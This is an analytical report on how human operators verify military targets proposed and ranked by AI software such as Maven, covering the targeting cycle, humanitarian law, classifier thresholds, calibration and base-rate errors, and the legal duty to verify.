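# Human checks on AI-ranked military targets before a strike

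## The steps from a possible target to a strike

Targeting is the process by which armed forces decide what or whom to act against, rank the candidates by priority and choose a means of acting against each. The strike is one step in this process, which can begin weeks earlier and continues afterwards, and the means may be a cyber operation rather than a bomb, as Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026) point out in *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*.

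Several armed forces now use machine-learning software in this process. Some programs only sort intelligence, while others propose particular people and buildings as possible targets and rank them. Each proposal then goes to a trained operator whose job is to reject it if it is wrong. The operator's ability to catch mistakes depends on what the law requires at each step and on who else looks at the proposal before and after.

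### Three rules an attack has to meet

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict. Three of its rules matter here, and their fullest written form is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty.

Under the rule of distinction (Articles 48, 51 and 52), attackers may target only fighters, civilians who are taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank meets the first condition by its nature. A warehouse usually meets it only if someone has put it to military use or plans to, so its status depends largely on what is inside.

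The rule of precautions (Article 57) applies before and during an attack. Those who plan or decide on the attack must do everything feasible to confirm that the target is lawful. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimize civilian harm, and they must call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations.

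Proportionality (Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii)) rules out an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. An attack has to pass all three tests. For example, a warehouse that holds rockets may still be off limits on market day because the street outside is full of civilians.

The United States and Israel never became parties to the Protocol, but the three rules still bind them as customary international law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. Both governments accept the core of the rules as custom. The disputes are over details, such as how strongly an attacker must presume civilian status when in doubt.

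Commanders add rules of engagement, which can be stricter than the law. These orders set out when, against whom and on whose authority their forces may use force. Tollast and colleagues write that in Britain a separate Targeting and Effects Directive defines who or what counts as a target and who can take which decision, and that ministers and senior officials keep some decisions on very sensitive targets.

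### One warehouse through six phases

The United States and NATO both organise targeting as a cycle of six phases. The most detailed public account is *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officers. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) describes a cycle with largely the same logic. A newer American version may exist, since current publications are open online only to holders of a military access card, according to the Joint Chiefs' chart of doctrine, *Joint Doctrine Pubs* (March 2025).

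This invented example follows the American procedure. A program compares satellite images of a town behind the front and detects lorries at a warehouse on three successive nights. It puts the warehouse near the top of a list as a probable arms store. A row of houses stands behind the building.

Phase 1 took place before the program ran. The joint force commander, who leads the land, sea and air forces in an operation, set the objectives and issued guidance on which kinds of target come first, what evidence identifies them, and who may validate a target on the commander's behalf. If that guidance doesn't cover enemy supply, the warehouse is ruled out at once, whatever its score.

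Phase 2, target development and prioritisation, offers the most chances to stop a bad proposal. The operator, probably an intelligence analyst or a targeteer (a specialist in preparing targets), looks at the images that prompted the flag and at whatever else the staff know about the warehouse. If the lorries belong to a bakery, the operator should reject the proposal. If the operator passes it on, analysts open an electronic target folder, which holds the intelligence, operational and legal information on the warehouse. They add to the folder until it meets the command's quality standards, and the warehouse then becomes a candidate target.

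At this point the commander can ask intelligence agencies outside the staff whether the description of the building is right. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this vetting. They keep it optional because vetting every target would overload the agencies, and intend it for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or of mixed civilian and military use. A warehouse that looks like an obvious arms store may therefore never get an outside opinion, even if it looks that way mainly because a program gave it a high score. When the agencies do give an opinion, it does not restrict the commander's authority to attack.

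Validation, by contrast, applies to every candidate. A board or similar body checks the warehouse against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. The legal adviser, called the staff judge advocate in American forces, advises on the law and the rules, but the commander or someone acting on the commander's authority decides. If the warehouse passes, it goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if conditions apply to it, such as a ban on cluster munitions. A no-strike list covers protected places such as hospitals, schools, religious sites and the embassies of countries outside the war. If the folder contains evidence that the warehouse stores medicines for a hospital, the warehouse belongs on the no-strike list instead.

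In phase 3, capabilities analysis, specialists work out which weapons or other means could achieve the effect the commander wants. Trained and certified staff also prepare a collateral damage estimate, which forecasts the harm to civilians and civilian objects. Using a smaller weapon or striking at a different hour may reduce the expected harm. If it exceeds the limits for that theatre of war, the target is referred to the Secretary of Defense or the President under American procedure. The Joint Chiefs also insist that neither the decision to strike nor the decision to refer the case upward can rest on a casualty figure alone.

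In phase 4 the commander approves, amends or rejects the plan, which is a prioritised list with the warehouse as one line on it. Planners mark a cut line where they expect aircraft and munitions to run out, so the warehouse may escape attack because it falls below that line, whatever it contains. A commander who goes through a long list from a briefing is poorly placed to notice that one set of lorries carried flour. The approval carries legal responsibility, but its value as a check on facts depends heavily on the analysts' work in phase 2.

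Phase 5 is mission planning and execution. Days may have passed since validation, so the unit carrying out the strike must check again whether the target still matters, whether its location is accurate and whether anything around it has changed. For example, families who fled the fighting may now be sleeping in the warehouse. The legal duty to cancel or suspend the strike applies throughout this phase, as long as the strike can still be cancelled.

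In phase 6, combat assessment, staff estimate the damage, including damage to the houses, and advise whether to attack again. This is too late to prevent a mistaken strike on the warehouse, but staff may discover that reviewers approved a wrong proposal. The people reviewing the next proposal need to know about it.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the cycle as iterative and say that staff may work on several phases at once. The order above makes the decisions easier to follow, but a real headquarters will have hundreds of targets at different stages at the same time.

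### When the target appears during the operation

The warehouse went through deliberate targeting, in which staff identify and locate a target in advance, often by days or weeks. These planned targets are either scheduled for attack at a fixed time or on call, which means the plan is ready but no time has been set.

Dynamic targeting deals with targets of opportunity, usually within the current 24 hours. These are targets that staff knew about but had not selected for this round, or that nobody expected. For example, if no satellite had flagged the warehouse, a drone crew on another task might see men carrying long crates into it at noon. The staff would then work through a shorter sequence within phase 5: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The table is based on the Joint Chiefs of Staff's account, with the warehouse example added.

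| Step | What people do | How the warehouse can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Detect something and judge whether it could be a target | Staff discard it, add it to the no-strike list, keep looking, or hand it to deliberate targeting because it can wait |
| Fix | Point sensors at it to confirm its identity and exact position | No positive identification |
| Track | Keep watching it | If the sensors lose a target, staff go back to the fix step |
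| Target | Validate it against guidance, law and rules of engagement; estimate collateral damage; choose a means; seek approval | It fails a restriction, or the commander refuses |
| Engage | Send the order and monitor the attack | The situation changes and the controller halts the attack |
| Assess | Make a first estimate of the result | Too late, except to prevent a second strike |

The legal questions in the table also apply to dynamic targeting, but there is less time to answer them. The Joint Chiefs ask for the same general diligence as in deliberate targeting, yet accept that the folder for a dynamic target may be less detailed when the target reaches execution. They also say that an aircraft carrying both sensors and weapons can complete the find and fix steps almost together, after which coordination and approval take much less time. The commander may accept still more risk for a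 time-sensitive target, one that poses an imminent danger or offers a fleeting chance to strike.

Allies do not fully agree on which step should include identifying the target. The Joint Chiefs place positive identification in the fix step. NATO (2016), since replaced by a 2021 edition, recorded a reservation from Italy, which held that identification belongs in phase 5 only when the targeting is dynamic. On that view, staff must identify a warehouse before the mission starts if the strike is planned in advance. The difference could matter a good deal in a coalition, because one country's analysts may assume that the crew will confirm what the building is, while the crew assumes that the analysts already have.

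### Where software proposes and where it fires

Computers have helped with these steps for decades. A decision-support system here means software that proposes, scores or ranks options for a person who makes the decision. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates such systems to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives a simple example of an older system, a program that uses a formula to calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, so the same inputs always give the same answer. Newer systems learn their rules from large amounts of data, and it is often hard for anyone to follow how they get from input to output.

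AI is attractive partly because of the number of targets involved. Tollast and colleagues write that a counter-terrorism campaign might produce a planned operation every few weeks, whereas industrial warfare can produce hundreds of targets a day. They mention a European general who would like to identify 3,000 a day, which works out to one every 29 seconds around the clock. No staff could build target folders by hand at that rate, and it is far from obvious that a staff could check them that quickly either.

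*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) reviews the targeting cycle and separates actual uses of AI from hoped-for ones. Using AI to help with the commander's objectives is still mostly an aspiration. In target development, software reportedly already nominates and prioritises targets, for instance by picking out people whose daily movements resemble those of existing suspects. One American start-up has advertised a chatbot that helps choose a munition, and some commentators think AI could improve collateral damage estimates by mapping critical infrastructure. During execution, software can track a target's position, and afterwards it can help assess damage.

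These uses carry different risks for the person checking. Wood and colleagues separate programs that process intelligence from programs that nominate targets. In the warehouse example, a program that draws a box around every lorry in an image leaves the analyst to work out what the lorries mean, while one that returns "probable arms store, priority 4" has already drawn the inference, and the operator has to work backwards to check it. Blanchard and Bruun point out that ranking also steers what the user looks at in the first place. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens human judgement, and in many reported cases the software seems to have weakened it.

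Unlike a decision-support system, an autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without a further human decision once someone has activated it. It need not contain any AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. If an autonomous weapon marks a civilian or civilian object as a target, which is a false positive, it attacks unless something intervenes. A false positive from a decision-support system causes harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it, so the safeguard is that person's ability to challenge, correct or ignore it.

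The same machine can be a system that needs a human decision to engage or one that does not. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target the system has detected and selected, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that configuration, rules of engagement and command arrangements can determine which kind of system it is. Anyone asking whether a person checked the target before a particular launch would therefore need to know which mode the crew had selected.

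## How an AI system ranks potential targets

In the warehouse example, the program returned "probable arms store, priority 4" after several operations. Software detected lorries in satellite images, classified the building based on them, scored it, compared the score with a threshold and placed the building in a list. A mistake in any of these operations can produce the same result on the screen, so an operator who wants to check the result needs to know roughly how each one works.

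### From sensor data to a suggested weapon

An AI system starts with data, which may include satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted communications and reports from people on the ground. It first detects things of possible interest, such as a patch of pixels shaped like a vehicle. It then classifies each one. An object might be classified as a lorry or a rocket launcher, and a person as a member of an armed group or a civilian.

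A classifier usually returns a number along with the category. The number, often between 0 and 1, is higher the more closely the new case resembles the examples developers used to train the software. Someone chooses a threshold, and the software proposes whatever scores above it. A further calculation ranks the proposals, and some systems also suggest an aircraft or a gun for each.

General John Cogbill of the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, a rapid-deployment force that has tried out much of this software in exercises, described the process more briefly in a speech reported by MeriTalk (2024). He said the software takes in data, uses machine learning to identify potential targets and passes them digitally "to a shooter". His description leaves out the threshold and the ranking, the steps where people's choices most directly shape the list.

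### What Maven and Delta do

Maven Smart System is the American military's main software of this kind. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, and its principal contractor is the data-analysis company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a single map that combines sources analysts used to consult on separate terminals, sometimes as printouts. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

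Image-recognition models label possible targets in satellite or drone video, and the user sees a yellow box around each. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* mentions towed guns, radars, missile launchers and ships among the things these models can detect. Once the models have processed an image, the whole staff can see the detections live. Users can confirm or reject the labels. In the same program, they can also select a detected target, compare the aircraft and other means of attack within reach, order the strike and watch the result. CSIS mentions an algorithm that proposes and ranks these means, and lists time to strike, distance and fuel among the things the user can compare, though none of those three measures the danger to nearby homes.

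Maven also includes language models, which answer questions in ordinary English and search documents that users upload. A former technology chief of the programme told the journalist Katrina Manson that the models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time. A conclusion drawn from thousands of detections is harder for an operator to check than a single box around a lorry, which anyone can compare with the picture, because the operator has to go back through a good sample of the detections.

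The case for using AI this way rests mostly on volume and speed. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through the images it collects in a day. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) says that the XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people work that took 2,000 in 2003. It also quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who says that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot, but that AI can cut processes that took hours or even days to seconds.

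These figures don't measure the software's accuracy. In press-reported tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts from the corps, and it did worse outside the deserts that dominated its training data. Later models may well do better. But a reviewer most needs to know how many of the errors were civilian objects flagged as military, and a single success rate doesn't separate out those errors.

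Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, point out that Maven began as a tool for analysing video and that operators turned it to targeting by experimenting with it. They argue that a legal review of the first use may not cover the second. A model accurate enough to count vehicles on a road may also not be accurate enough to propose which one to attack. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and more than 100,000 by September 2026, according to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, though many of them probably never review a target.

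Ukraine's Delta is a digital map of the battlefield that combines drone video, satellite images, sensor data and observers' reports, so that one unit can see the enemy positions another has found. Ukraine has also developed software that recognises military vehicles in drone video. Either a soldier or an image model may therefore have identified a vehicle on such a map, and a reviewer would want to know which, because the two tend to make different mistakes.

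### Lawful targets and the signs that stand in for them

Software can look for the fact that makes someone a lawful target, or for signs that tend to go with it. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) bases much of its legal analysis on this difference. Suppose an army has correctly decided that people transporting munitions for an armed group are lawful targets. A program that detects this activity relies on the same fact as the army's legal decision. Wolf calls such a fact a legally determinative feature.

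A proxy feature is only evidence of a fact that makes someone a lawful target. Soldiers, for example, are lawful targets because they belong to the enemy's armed forces, and a uniform shows that they probably do. In a war between two regular armies, a uniform is such good evidence that the remaining doubt hardly matters. When fighters dress like civilians, an army that wants to identify them from data has to use weaker evidence. Wolf illustrates this with press reports, which he doesn't vouch for, that Israel used signs such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. Many people who aren't fighters would show one of these signs. A militant's cousin, for example, might be in the same family chat group.

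Several weak signs together can be strong evidence. In Wolf's example, a person who shows all ten features in a set has a 90% probability of belonging to the target group. If one feature is missing, the probability might be 80% or 75%, depending on which one. If two are missing, it might be 70%. Some features count against membership, so a 90% probability might fall to 0.1% if the data show that the person is a woman.

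Combining many weak signs can produce a strong prediction, but the prediction will be too confident if several signs reflect the same fact. Suppose 1 person in 50 is a fighter, so the odds are 1 to 49, and each of ten signs is twice as common among fighters as among civilians. If the signs are independent, each doubles the odds. Ten doublings raise them to about 21 to 1, a probability of 95%. Now suppose the ten signs reflect only three facts, as can happen when a family flees its home and changes its address, phone and daily movements at once. Three doublings give odds of 8 to 49, a probability of 14%, but a program that treats the ten signs as independent would still report 95%.

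Modern classifiers can learn from data how far signs overlap, so they can avoid the crude form of this mistake. But they learn the overlap in the population that supplied the data. In a war that drives hundreds of thousands of people from their homes, frequent changes of address may suddenly be of very little use as a sign.

Training data can also introduce an unintended proxy. Wolf describes a data set in which most of the targets belong to one ethnic group and most of the civilians to another. The software may learn to treat the first group's appearance or dress as a sign of being a target. If an army uses the software where civilians also belong to the first group, more of those civilians will end up on the target list.

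After software has classified people, they still have to be found. Wolf observes that established procedures usually involve only one of these two tasks. Soldiers who meet a man in enemy uniform don't need his name, and those looking for a particular man don't need to work out which group he belongs to. A system that classifies people from records and locates them later has to get both right. It may correctly classify a phone's owner as a fighter and still lead to a strike on the owner's brother, who is carrying the phone that day.

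### One list at two thresholds

In an invented example, a program examines 5,000 objects, of which 100 are military and 4,900 are civilian. At the threshold set for it, the program finds 90% of the military objects and wrongly flags 1% of the civilian ones. Its list contains 90 military objects and 49 civilian ones, so about 35% of the 139 proposals are false positives.

An error rate of 1% produces such a list because there are 49 civilian objects for every military one. The developer could truthfully say that the program classified 98.8% of the objects correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would be correct for 98% of them.

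At a stricter threshold, the program finds only 60% of the military objects but wrongly flags 0.1% of the civilian ones. The table compares the two thresholds and adds a district where the program has the same error rates as at the lower threshold but only 20 of the 5,000 objects are military.

| Setting | Military objects proposed | Military objects missed | Civilian objects proposed | Civilian share of the list |
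|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold, 100 military objects | 90 | 10 | 49 | 35% |
| Stricter threshold, 100 military objects | 60 | 40 | about 5 | 8% |
| Lower threshold, 20 military objects | 18 | 2 | about 50 | 73% |

Lowering the threshold from the strict setting to the looser one adds about 74 proposals, of which 30 are military and 44 are civilian. A commander who asks for a longer list therefore gets additions that are mostly wrong, which the average for the whole list doesn't show because most of the list is still correct.

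The strict setting also carries a risk, because if the 40 missed objects are rocket launchers, they may go on firing. Wolf calls this a dilemma and gives a starker example, in which people who match a full set of features are targets with 99% probability, but only half of the actual targets match the full set. Accepting a nine-tenths match would find more targets but also select more civilians. Reports about Lavender, an Israeli program said to have rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100, describe this kind of cut-off.

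Wolf argues that the legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target covers the choice of threshold and features. Of the possible precautions, he puts measuring how often the system is wrong first, because only then can anyone judge whether an improvement is worth the military disadvantage. If two proposals in ten are wrong, halving the errors spares many people, and the army may have to accept a slower program. If one in a hundred is wrong, the same delay spares far fewer. This seems right, and it means that an army that has never measured the error rate can't seriously claim to have weighed the threshold.

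Anyone who asks for a system's error rate should also ask what it measures. Wolf uses "rate of false positives" for both the share of civilians that a system flags and the share of its proposals that are wrong. In the example, the first is 1% and the second is 35%. The second is the error rate the operator faces, and it changes with the number of real targets in the area, as the last row of the table shows.

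### Ranking is a separate choice

Classification doesn't rank the 139 proposals it produces. Staff could sort them by probability, most certain first. But an army that can't attack everything will also care how much each target matters, and a simple way to combine the two is to multiply each target's value by its probability.

Suppose a suspected command post has a value of 10 and a probability of 50%, while a suspected fuel lorry has a value of 4 and a probability of 95%. Multiplying value by probability gives 5 for the command post and 3.8 for the lorry, so the command post ranks first despite a 50% chance that it is something else. It would outrank the lorry at any probability above 38%. If the threshold is low enough to admit such cases, the least certain proposals can top the list.

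This formula counts the attacker's gain if the proposal is right but ignores the harm if it is wrong. Suppose the staff subtract a penalty equal to the chance of error multiplied by the harm of hitting a civilian object. If that harm is 3 on the same scale, the command post scores 5 minus 1.5, or 3.5, and the lorry scores 3.8 minus 0.15, or 3.65. The lorry now ranks first, although the classifier and its probabilities haven't changed.

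Staff could instead require a probability of at least 90% before anything enters the list, and only then sort by value. The command post would then stay off the list until someone found better evidence. A penalty in the formula can't replace this threshold, because the law doesn't let an attacker use a target's high value to make up for weak evidence that it is a military objective.

Ranking doubtful cases first isn't always bad, because they may get more attention if reviewers start at the top while they are fresh. The danger is that people read "priority 1" as "most certain". Showing value and probability in separate columns, rather than as a single number, would make the difference hard to miss.

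Ranking also tends to collect errors that overstate an object's value near the top of the list. If the software mistakes a water tanker for a rocket launcher, it gives the tanker a launcher's high value and moves it up the list. An object that the software wrongly rates as unimportant moves down and may fall below the cut line, where no reviewer will see it. False positives may therefore be more common near the top than across the list as a whole.

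### When a score of 0.94 means 94%

A score of 0.94 means a 94% chance that the object is military only if the system is calibrated, though people naturally read it that way regardless. A system is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. To test this, staff would gather many past proposals that scored close to 0.94, establish what each object really was, and count how many were military. The system is calibrated at that level if about 94 in 100 were, and overconfident if only 70 were.

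A system can sort well and still be badly calibrated. Halving all its scores, for example, would leave the order unchanged. Poor calibration does no harm as long as staff use the scores only for sorting, but it matters when they multiply the scores by each target's value or set a threshold that they believe represents a certain level of risk. If the command post's score should have been 30% rather than 50%, its product should be 3 rather than 5, and it should rank below the lorry even without a penalty.

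Calibration can also fail when software moves from testing to the field. Suppose developers test a classifier on a collection in which half the objects are military, and find that 94% of the objects scoring 0.94 are military. They then apply it to the 5,000 objects, of which only 2% are military. In the test collection, the odds that an object was military started even, and a score of 0.94 raised them to about 16 to 1. In the field, the odds start at 1 to 49, so the same evidence raises them to only about 1 to 3. An object scoring 0.94 now has about a 24% chance of being military, although nothing is wrong with the images and the software works as designed. Engineers can correct for this if they have a decent estimate of how common real targets are, but in a war they often don't have one.

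Average accuracy can also hide differences between types of target. A system might be right 99% of the time about tanks scoring 0.94 but only 75% of the time about buildings with the same score. If most of the test cases were tanks, the average would overstate the system's accuracy on buildings. An operator who reviews warehouses therefore needs to know how accurate the system is on warehouses specifically.

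Checking any of this requires knowing the truth about past cases, and armed forces often don't know it. Staff have little reason to investigate a proposal that a reviewer rejected, and after a strike the evidence may be buried under rubble. If the record counts every approved proposal as correct, the software will appear well calibrated mainly because reviewers agreed with it.

### Old data and changed surroundings

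A score reflects the data used to calculate it, which may be older than they appear. Software might recalculate the warehouse's score this morning from photographs taken last week, and the rockets may have left since then. The score's time stamp shows only when it was calculated, so the operator also needs the date of each image and report.

Even when the data are current, the surroundings may have changed since the system was trained. Assaad and Dorsey consider it almost impossible to assemble a data set that captures every aspect of a battlefield, because battlefields differ in size, terrain and population, and civilians keep moving through them. Simulations don't fully solve the problem because they can't reproduce everything that happens in battle. Fighters also adapt. If they learn that changing phones often attracts attention, they may keep their old ones, and the people flagged for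 changing phones will then be mostly civilians.

The software can also change. Maven's language functions relied on Anthropic's Claude model. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which, according to CSIS, requires contractors to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. Testers who measured an error rate with one model would have to measure it again with its replacement, because they can infer little about the new model from the earlier result.

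### Why a score of 0.94 is not a legal finding

If the warehouse scores 0.94, the system is properly calibrated for warehouses, and the data are from this morning, there is a 94% probability that the building is an arms store. Whether arms stores of this kind are lawful targets is a separate judgement, which Wolf calls legal qualification. He finds few signs that states intend to hand it to software. If people got that judgement wrong, even a perfect classifier would identify civilian objects as targets.

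A person correctly classified as a member of an armed group may still be protected from attack, for example because he is wounded and out of the fight or has surrendered. A score based on months of phone records is unlikely to reflect what happened to him an hour ago. The score also doesn't account for the houses behind the warehouse. Assaad and Dorsey write that developers rarely build safeguards for proportionality into these systems, and they doubt that doing so is technically possible.

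The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and it sets no percentage at which verification is complete. If a drone is already overhead and could settle the question in ten minutes, a score of 0.94 is little reason to skip that check. Even if the scores are perfectly calibrated, about six of every 100 proposals scored 0.94 will be wrong. Operators can use the score to decide which proposals to check most closely, but they can't tell from it which six are wrong.

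### How software could reduce mistakes

People also make serious targeting mistakes without this software. NATO attacked the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war because those responsible mistook it for a different building. Although Wolf is concerned about proxies, he sees no inherent reason why a system that combines software and people must produce more false positives than people working alone.

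The more promising uses have the software look for reasons not to attack. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, a 2025 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a Palantir tool that searches a circle around each proposed target for schools, hospitals, housing and similar places. It always consults the American no-strike list, and commanders can add other data, choose the radius and require several such checks during the process. Since the no-strike list can be out of date, Palantir suggests adding phone locations, recent photographs and reports from aid workers or journalists. Much of that material exists only as documents, videos and social media posts, which staff could hardly review by hand in time. Another Palantir program uses AI to detect civilians who are only passing through an area, and users can confirm or reject what it finds.

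A second program could considerably reduce the share of civilian objects on the list. Suppose it examined the 139 proposals, recognised 80% of the 49 civilian objects and wrongly ruled out 5% of the 90 military ones. About 10 civilian and 85 military objects would remain. The civilian share would fall from 35% to about 10%, and four or five military objects would be lost. A stricter threshold reduced the civilian share to 8%, but it lost 30 military objects.

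That result depends on the two programs making different mistakes. If the first flagged a clinic because its map was old, and the second uses the same map, the second check won't catch the error. An empty search result can also mislead, because it shows only that the chosen data contain no protected site within the chosen radius. A family that moved into a warehouse yesterday may not appear in those data.

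The claims about these tools' benefits come largely from the company that sells them, and Air & Space Forces Magazine gives no measurement of how many mistakes they prevent. Assaad and Dorsey are sceptical of such claims in general. They accept that AI could improve humanitarian outcomes if armed forces properly constrain it, but they think developers and militaries are putting speed ahead of testing. They also cite reports that AI systems contributed to greater civilian harm in Gaza.

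The effect on civilians probably depends largely on how a headquarters uses the time that AI saves. An analyst who saves an hour on one building can spend it looking for the people inside or move on to the next ten proposals. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns to reduce civilian casualties, thinks AI could help armed forces improve their record on such casualties, but she also sees a tension between its speed and the need to study the people around a target. David Deptula, a retired American general, supports software that looks for civilians but doubts that he would use it in a war with China. He expects thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day in such a war and thinks many of the most important ones would be far from civilians. If he is right, staff would stop using the software in the kind of war that leaves them the least time to look for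 civilians by other means.

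## Verifying a proposed target and applying the rules of engagement

A ranked list can spare people the work of finding candidate targets, but they still have to verify them. Under Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, anyone who plans an attack or decides on it must make every feasible effort to check that the target is a military objective rather than a civilian or a civilian object, that it has no special protection such as hospitals have, and that nothing else in the Protocol forbids the attack. Wolf thinks the customary version of the rule probably covers wars against armed groups as well as wars between states.

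The duty to verify a target applies to anyone with discretion in how the attack is carried out, which may include an operator who recommends targets but can't order a strike. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, quotes the British military manual, under which responsibility runs from commanders-in-chief down to single soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. It is less clear whether the duty covers an analyst who can only reject proposals. Still, a commander who relies on that analyst can hardly claim to have done everything feasible if the analyst did nothing.

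The duty concerns effort rather than results. When states negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s, one draft would have required attackers to "ensure" that they had identified a military objective. The British delegation called that unrealistic, and the conference settled on requiring what was "feasible". A mistaken strike therefore does not automatically breach this rule, but an attacker who checks nothing may well breach it even if the strike happens to hit a lawful target.

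### Where a false positive can enter

Wolf divides the use of a decision-support system into stages and argues that the duty to verify applies to all of them, because a mistake at any stage can lead to an attack on a civilian.

The process starts with legal qualification, in which people decide what may lawfully be attacked. They can do this for one bridge or one person, or for a whole class, such as all active members of an armed group who aren't wounded or captured. Suppose an army wrongly decides that everyone on an armed group's payroll is a lawful target, including the teachers in schools the group runs. An operator who compares each proposed target with the army's definition won't catch the mistake, because it is in the definition.

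The army then chooses a method for deciding who or what belongs to the class. Soldiers can judge on the spot, analysts can work from files, or software can make proposals for a person to confirm. If analysts alone would make fewer mistakes but get through fewer cases, an army that chooses the software gains speed but kills more civilians. The software may instead make fewer mistakes than analysts alone, and an army that hasn't compared the two methods doesn't know whether its choice kills more civilians or fewer.

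The next step is choosing features, and the danger is relying on proxies that civilians share. For example, lorries arriving at night could indicate either an arms store or a bakery.

Classification applies those features to a particular case, and the software can malfunction at this step, for example by mistaking shadows for lorries. Wolf distinguishes this kind of error from a poor choice of features. An operator who looks at the image can see that there are no lorries. But if the features are poorly chosen and the software flags real lorries that belong to a bakery, the image matches the label, and the operator can't find the mistake by comparing them.

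Finally, people have to identify and locate what they have classified, which again means choosing a method and features. They might look for a face or a phone. As before, with a stricter threshold for a match, they mistake fewer strangers for the target but miss more targets. In Wolf's example, which involves no AI, an army gathers good evidence that a factory is a military objective, then orders its pilots to bomb from a great height to keep them safe. From that height, the pilots can't tell the factory from similar ones that make civilian goods.

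When lawyers give examples of the duty to verify, most concern legal qualification. Wolf replies that careful qualification would be worthless if an army could then lawfully identify targets sloppily. He also cites the committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes tribunal's prosecutor. It said commanders must set up effective intelligence gathering and direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets properly. This seems convincing, and it means the operator can't perform the whole duty alone, because the people who chose the features the system uses, perhaps a year earlier and in another country, were already deciding how many civilians would appear on the operator's screen.

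### Four things a verifier has to do

Sari writes about autonomous weapons, but he derives his account of verification from the general rule, so it also applies to proposals that a person reviews. He divides the duty into four parts: gathering information, judging its reliability, classifying the target under the law, and confirming that the object about to be attacked is the one the information describes. He calls the last part individuation.

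For the warehouse, gathering information means finding out about the building and the fighting around it, because the military advantage of destroying the building depends on both. Judging whether that information is reliable is a separate task. The American law of war manual puts a review of the information's accuracy and reliability first in its list of feasible precautions, and the Danish manual calls for several types of information, preferably independent of each other. Three reports of rockets in the warehouse count as one if they all come from the same informant. Sari considers reliability hard to assess automatically because judging a source's credibility is largely qualitative.

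Legal characterisation, the only element the article spells out, then applies the definition of a military objective to the facts. Individuation links the result to a specific building. Excellent evidence about a warehouse on the north side of a street does not support a strike if the coordinates are for the one on the south side.

All four elements concern a particular target. An analyst can know that rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the shape in an image is a launcher or a lorry. Sari cites the *Strugar* case, about the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik in Croatia. The judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target, found none, and did not accept a bare claim that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. By the same reasoning, a high score for "buildings of this type" would be a poor defence for attacking one of them.

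A board validates a target as its folder describes it, sometimes weeks before the strike. The Danish and Norwegian manuals state that putting a target on an approved list doesn't complete the duty, and the British manual gives the example of a headquarters that stops being a military objective when the unit moves elsewhere. According to Sari, attackers complete verification only when they confirm the actual target just before the attack. An operator working earlier in the process should therefore be wary of marking a proposal "verified". Recording which of the four elements someone has completed, and on what date, would be more accurate and more useful to the next person.

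### Two ways to catch a mistake

Wolf describes two ways an operator can catch a false positive. In a plausibility test, the operator looks at the proposal and some of the data behind it to judge whether the proposal looks right. The operator can also check the proposal against information the system did not use (called an outside check below).

A plausibility test can't reconstruct everything the software did. Wolf doubts that anyone could retrace a classification that combines many features, especially under time pressure, and he compares the test to gut feeling. He expects the test's success to depend on the time available, the operator's training and working hours, and how easy the system is to understand. The test is still worth doing because it can catch shadows labelled as lorries, an image from the wrong month or a label that makes no sense.

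A plausibility test does little to catch errors that are also present in the data. Suppose the software flags ten civilian warehouses as arms stores. In three cases it mistook something else for lorries, and in the other seven it correctly detected lorries that were there for innocent reasons. Even a perfect plausibility test would catch only the first three. For the other seven, the operator needs a business register, a daytime photograph or someone who knows the town.

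New information can change the odds much more than a second opinion on the same image. Suppose a score means that the odds are 3 to 1 that a warehouse is an arms store, or 75%. If the operator looks at the same image, sees the same lorries and agrees, the odds hardly change, because the operator's opinion and the score are based on the same evidence. If a drone then films customers coming and going by day, which is 20 times as common at ordinary warehouses as at arms stores, the odds fall to 3 to 20, or about 13%. If the drone instead films armed guards, who are ten times as common at arms stores, the odds rise to 30 to 1, or about 97%.

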